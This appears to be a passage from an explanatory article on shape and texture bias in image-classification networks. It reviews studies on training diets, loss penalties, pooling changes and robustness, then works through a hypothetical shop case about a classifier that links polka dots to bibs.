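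A newer approach changes the images over the course of training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) estimates how sharpness, contrast and colour vision develop from birth to age 25, and degrades the training images to match. Early images are blurred and pale and lack faint detail, while later ones are normal. One version raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.70 and its accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0% on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Another reached a shape bias of 0.90, but the researchers picked both versions from a larger set of trials partly for their shape bias.

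Contrast mattered more than blur. Shape bias was 0.73 with the contrast schedule alone, 0.41 with blur alone, and 0.85 with all three together. Lu and colleagues also tested whether networks could recognise shapes formed by the arrangement of a whole scene. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of these pictures, one trained on stylised images in 14.3%, and the most shape-biased of the new networks in 36.2%. Training on stylised images helped little, as with the visual anagrams.

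### Changing the loss or the network

In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a penalty to the training loss. The first three layers of a ResNet-18 process each input twice, once intact and once with its fine detail filtered out. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the two sets of responses, multiplied by 0.2. In principle, this discourages filters that respond to fine texture. But smaller weights shrink both sets of responses, and the normalisation layers of a standard ResNet can scale them up again, so the penalty can fall without changing which features the network uses.

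On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 68.3% to 68.6%. It improved by 1.9 points on blurred images and fell by 1.9 on noisy ones. A second method, which pulls together the network's representations of images from the same class, reached 69.1%. Repeated runs would be needed to confirm gains this small. Ranabhat and colleagues did not measure shape bias, and they concede that the second method may reward backgrounds or other accidental features shared by a class. If most bibs in a training set have dots, pulling their representations together could even strengthen the association between dots and bibs.

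In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) modify max-pooling, which keeps the highest response in each small window. They spread out the positions in the window so that it covers a wider area, aiming to help the network combine information from further apart. They then train only the final classification layer, leaving the filters unchanged.

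To tell which datasets will benefit from the wider pooling, they also propose smoothing away the fine detail in each picture and measuring how similar the result is to the original, with 1 meaning identical. They recommend the wider pooling for datasets that score above 0.8.

| Dataset | Similarity after smoothing | Accuracy, standard pooling | Accuracy, wider pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 53.6% |
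| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| DTD textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 58.7% |

The rule works poorly for this method, since only two of the four datasets above 0.8 improved. It worked better for a network whose convolutions had been widened before training on ImageNet, which outperformed the standard network on all four. However, that network lost 26.5 points on dog breeds, so altering a finished network does not fully explain the loss there. The score is also unsuitable for polka dots, because the smoothing preserves strong edges and a bold dot would count as shape.

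### Correcting one association

All these remedies act on every class, so a fix for bibs could make the network worse at telling a silky terrier from a Yorkshire terrier. Rebalancing the training images is narrower. Suppose 260 of 1,300 bib photographs have dots, and the goal is 5%, the share among shower curtains. If each dotted bib photograph has a weight of 0.21 during training, the 260 count as about 55. Together with the 1,040 plain ones, they make up 5% of the total weight. Scaling up all the bib weights by 19% then keeps the class as influential as before.

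Weighting the bib images requires no new photographs, but it cannot match the share of dotted images in every rival class at once. If 5% of shower curtains and 12% of ties have dots, then under any weighting dots will still help distinguish bibs from at least one of those classes. Collecting more photographs of dotted shower curtains or plain bibs would help.

Editing the photographs can break the link between dots and the class more completely. The researcher makes two versions of each photograph of cloth, one with dots and one without, and gives both the same label. Dots then carry no information about the class within the edited set. Every class needs the same edits, and the network should also train on unedited photographs.

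Retraining only the final layer on the balanced images is a reasonable first attempt because it takes little compute and the network may already contain enough other information about bibs. If the association remains, the earlier layers probably need to change too.

### Shape bias and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues argued that a network that relies on shape should cope better with poor images, because noise, rain and snow distort local textures while leaving an object's shape fairly stable. Joint training on stylised and ordinary photographs supported this, reducing ResNet-50's error score on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, from 76.7 to 69.3. But stylisation also exposes a network to much more varied images, which could explain the gain by itself.

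One result in the comparison by Li and colleagues weakens the original explanation. The network trained only on stylised images had an error score of 77.3 on ImageNet-C, compared with 75.0 for their ordinary ResNet-50. The stylised-image network's low accuracy on clean photographs probably contributed to its higher error, but its strong shape bias was not enough to make it robust on this benchmark.

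Mummadi and colleagues separated the two explanations by training ResNet-18 networks on different combinations of photographs, outlines and painting styles, using 20 ImageNet classes. Every network except the one trained only on photographs had a second stage of training that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences in that accuracy cannot explain the results.

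| Added training images | Shape answers, of 100 | Texture answers, of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Outlines | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised outlines | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Outlines, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised outlines blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on outlines produced more shape answers than training on stylised photographs, but it did not improve robustness. Training on the blended images gave the best robustness with a fairly weak shape bias. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between shape answers and accuracy on corrupted images is about −0.14. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the varied styles make the networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Stylising photographs with other photographs instead of paintings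 worked nearly as well.

This is good evidence against a general rule that more shape bias brings more robustness. It does not rule out that shape helps robustness, because what a network learns about shape from black-and-white outlines may not carry over well to noisy photographs.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, used a wider range of tests to compare 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in training. Models with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on images like those in ImageNet. Adversarially trained models did best on sketches and other renditions, and against adversarial attacks, when their shape bias was around 0.5. Among the other models, shape bias was only moderately linked to accuracy on renditions.

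Their ImageNet-A result is relevant to the claim by Hoak and colleagues that texture bias explains natural adversarial examples. Only models with a strong texture bias improved much on those photographs. The best one had a shape bias of 0.17, although the model with the strongest texture bias (a shape bias of 0.13) did 10.4% worse. If texture bias were the main cause of the errors, one would expect the opposite. However, better training recipes may have raised accuracy for reasons unrelated to texture bias, and a correlation across 48 models cannot separate the effects of training and texture bias.

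The ratio itself causes some of the confusion. Kim and colleagues found that with the old conflict images, accuracy correlated with texture preference when they varied the training of a ResNet-50, and with shape preference when they varied the architecture. Hermann and colleagues had seen the same reversal. When Kim and colleagues measured sensitivity to shape and texture separately, the more accurate ResNet-50s were better at using both. This fits the gains that Li and colleagues got from labelling both cues. The higher sensitivity may also be a more general effect, since a network that recognises photographs well will probably recognise most clear images better.

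A shape-bias score is therefore a poor target for a fix. Doshi and colleagues raised it just by changing the test images, as the earlier tests with white backgrounds had done. The version by Lu and colleagues that gained both shape bias and accuracy shows that there is no fixed trade-off between the two, at least on ecoset. Accuracy on noisy or foggy images is a more direct measure of robustness to those conditions.

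### A decision for polka dots and bibs

Suppose an online shop uses a classifier to sort photographs of cloth goods, and the classifier's association table links dots to "bib". Dots do not define a bib, and the shop also sells dotted ties and pillows, so the association may need correcting. Before correcting it, the shop should find out how many errors the dots cause.

ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of bibs are too few for this. The shop needs new photographs from its own stock, say 500 each of dotted bibs, plain bibs, other dotted goods and other plain goods. In both bib groups, half the photographs should show the bib on a baby and half should show it laid flat. Repainting some of the cloth, with suitable controls, would show how much of any difference comes from the dots themselves.

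Before testing a fix, the shop should also set its conditions for accepting it. It might require that false "bib" labels on dotted goods fall by at least half, that accuracy on bibs and on other goods drop by no more than one percentage point, and that accuracy on any group of bibs drop by no more than three. It then trains several networks on the original data and several on the balanced data. The averages here are made up.

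| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Dotted bibs recognised | 80% | 76% |
| Plain bibs recognised | 70% | 75% |
| Other dotted goods labelled "bib" | 12% | 3% |
| Other plain goods labelled "bib" | 2% | 2% |
| Bibs on a baby recognised | 84% | 93% |
| Bibs laid flat recognised | 66% | 58% |

False "bib" labels on dotted goods show the clearest improvement, falling by 9 points, plus or minus about 3 for one pair of networks. Accuracy on plain bibs rises by 5 points, but the uncertainty is about as large. Accuracy on all bibs rises from 75% to 75.5% and would not reveal a problem.

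In the last two rows, recognition of bibs on a baby rises by 9 points, while recognition of bibs laid flat falls by 8, give or take about 6. The network probably now relies less on dots and more on the baby. Covering the baby's face in the photographs would test this. If accuracy on those bibs drops much further than it did with the original network, the fix has strengthened another shortcut.

A network that can no longer use dots to identify bibs may use stripes instead, since the DTD table already linked banded images to bibs. The shop should therefore recompute the "bib" column for all the textures, and repeat the test in greyscale in case the network now relies on pastel colours. It should also recompute the row for dots, because a lower rate for "bib" helps little if the network now misclassifies other dotted objects, for example by labelling dotted ties as shower curtains.

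The shop should reject the fix because dotted bibs and bibs laid flat both lose more than three points. The obvious next step is to add training photographs of bibs laid flat, both dotted and plain, and of babies without bibs, then run the same tests on new photographs. Reusing the old test set after each attempt would gradually fit the fix to those pictures.
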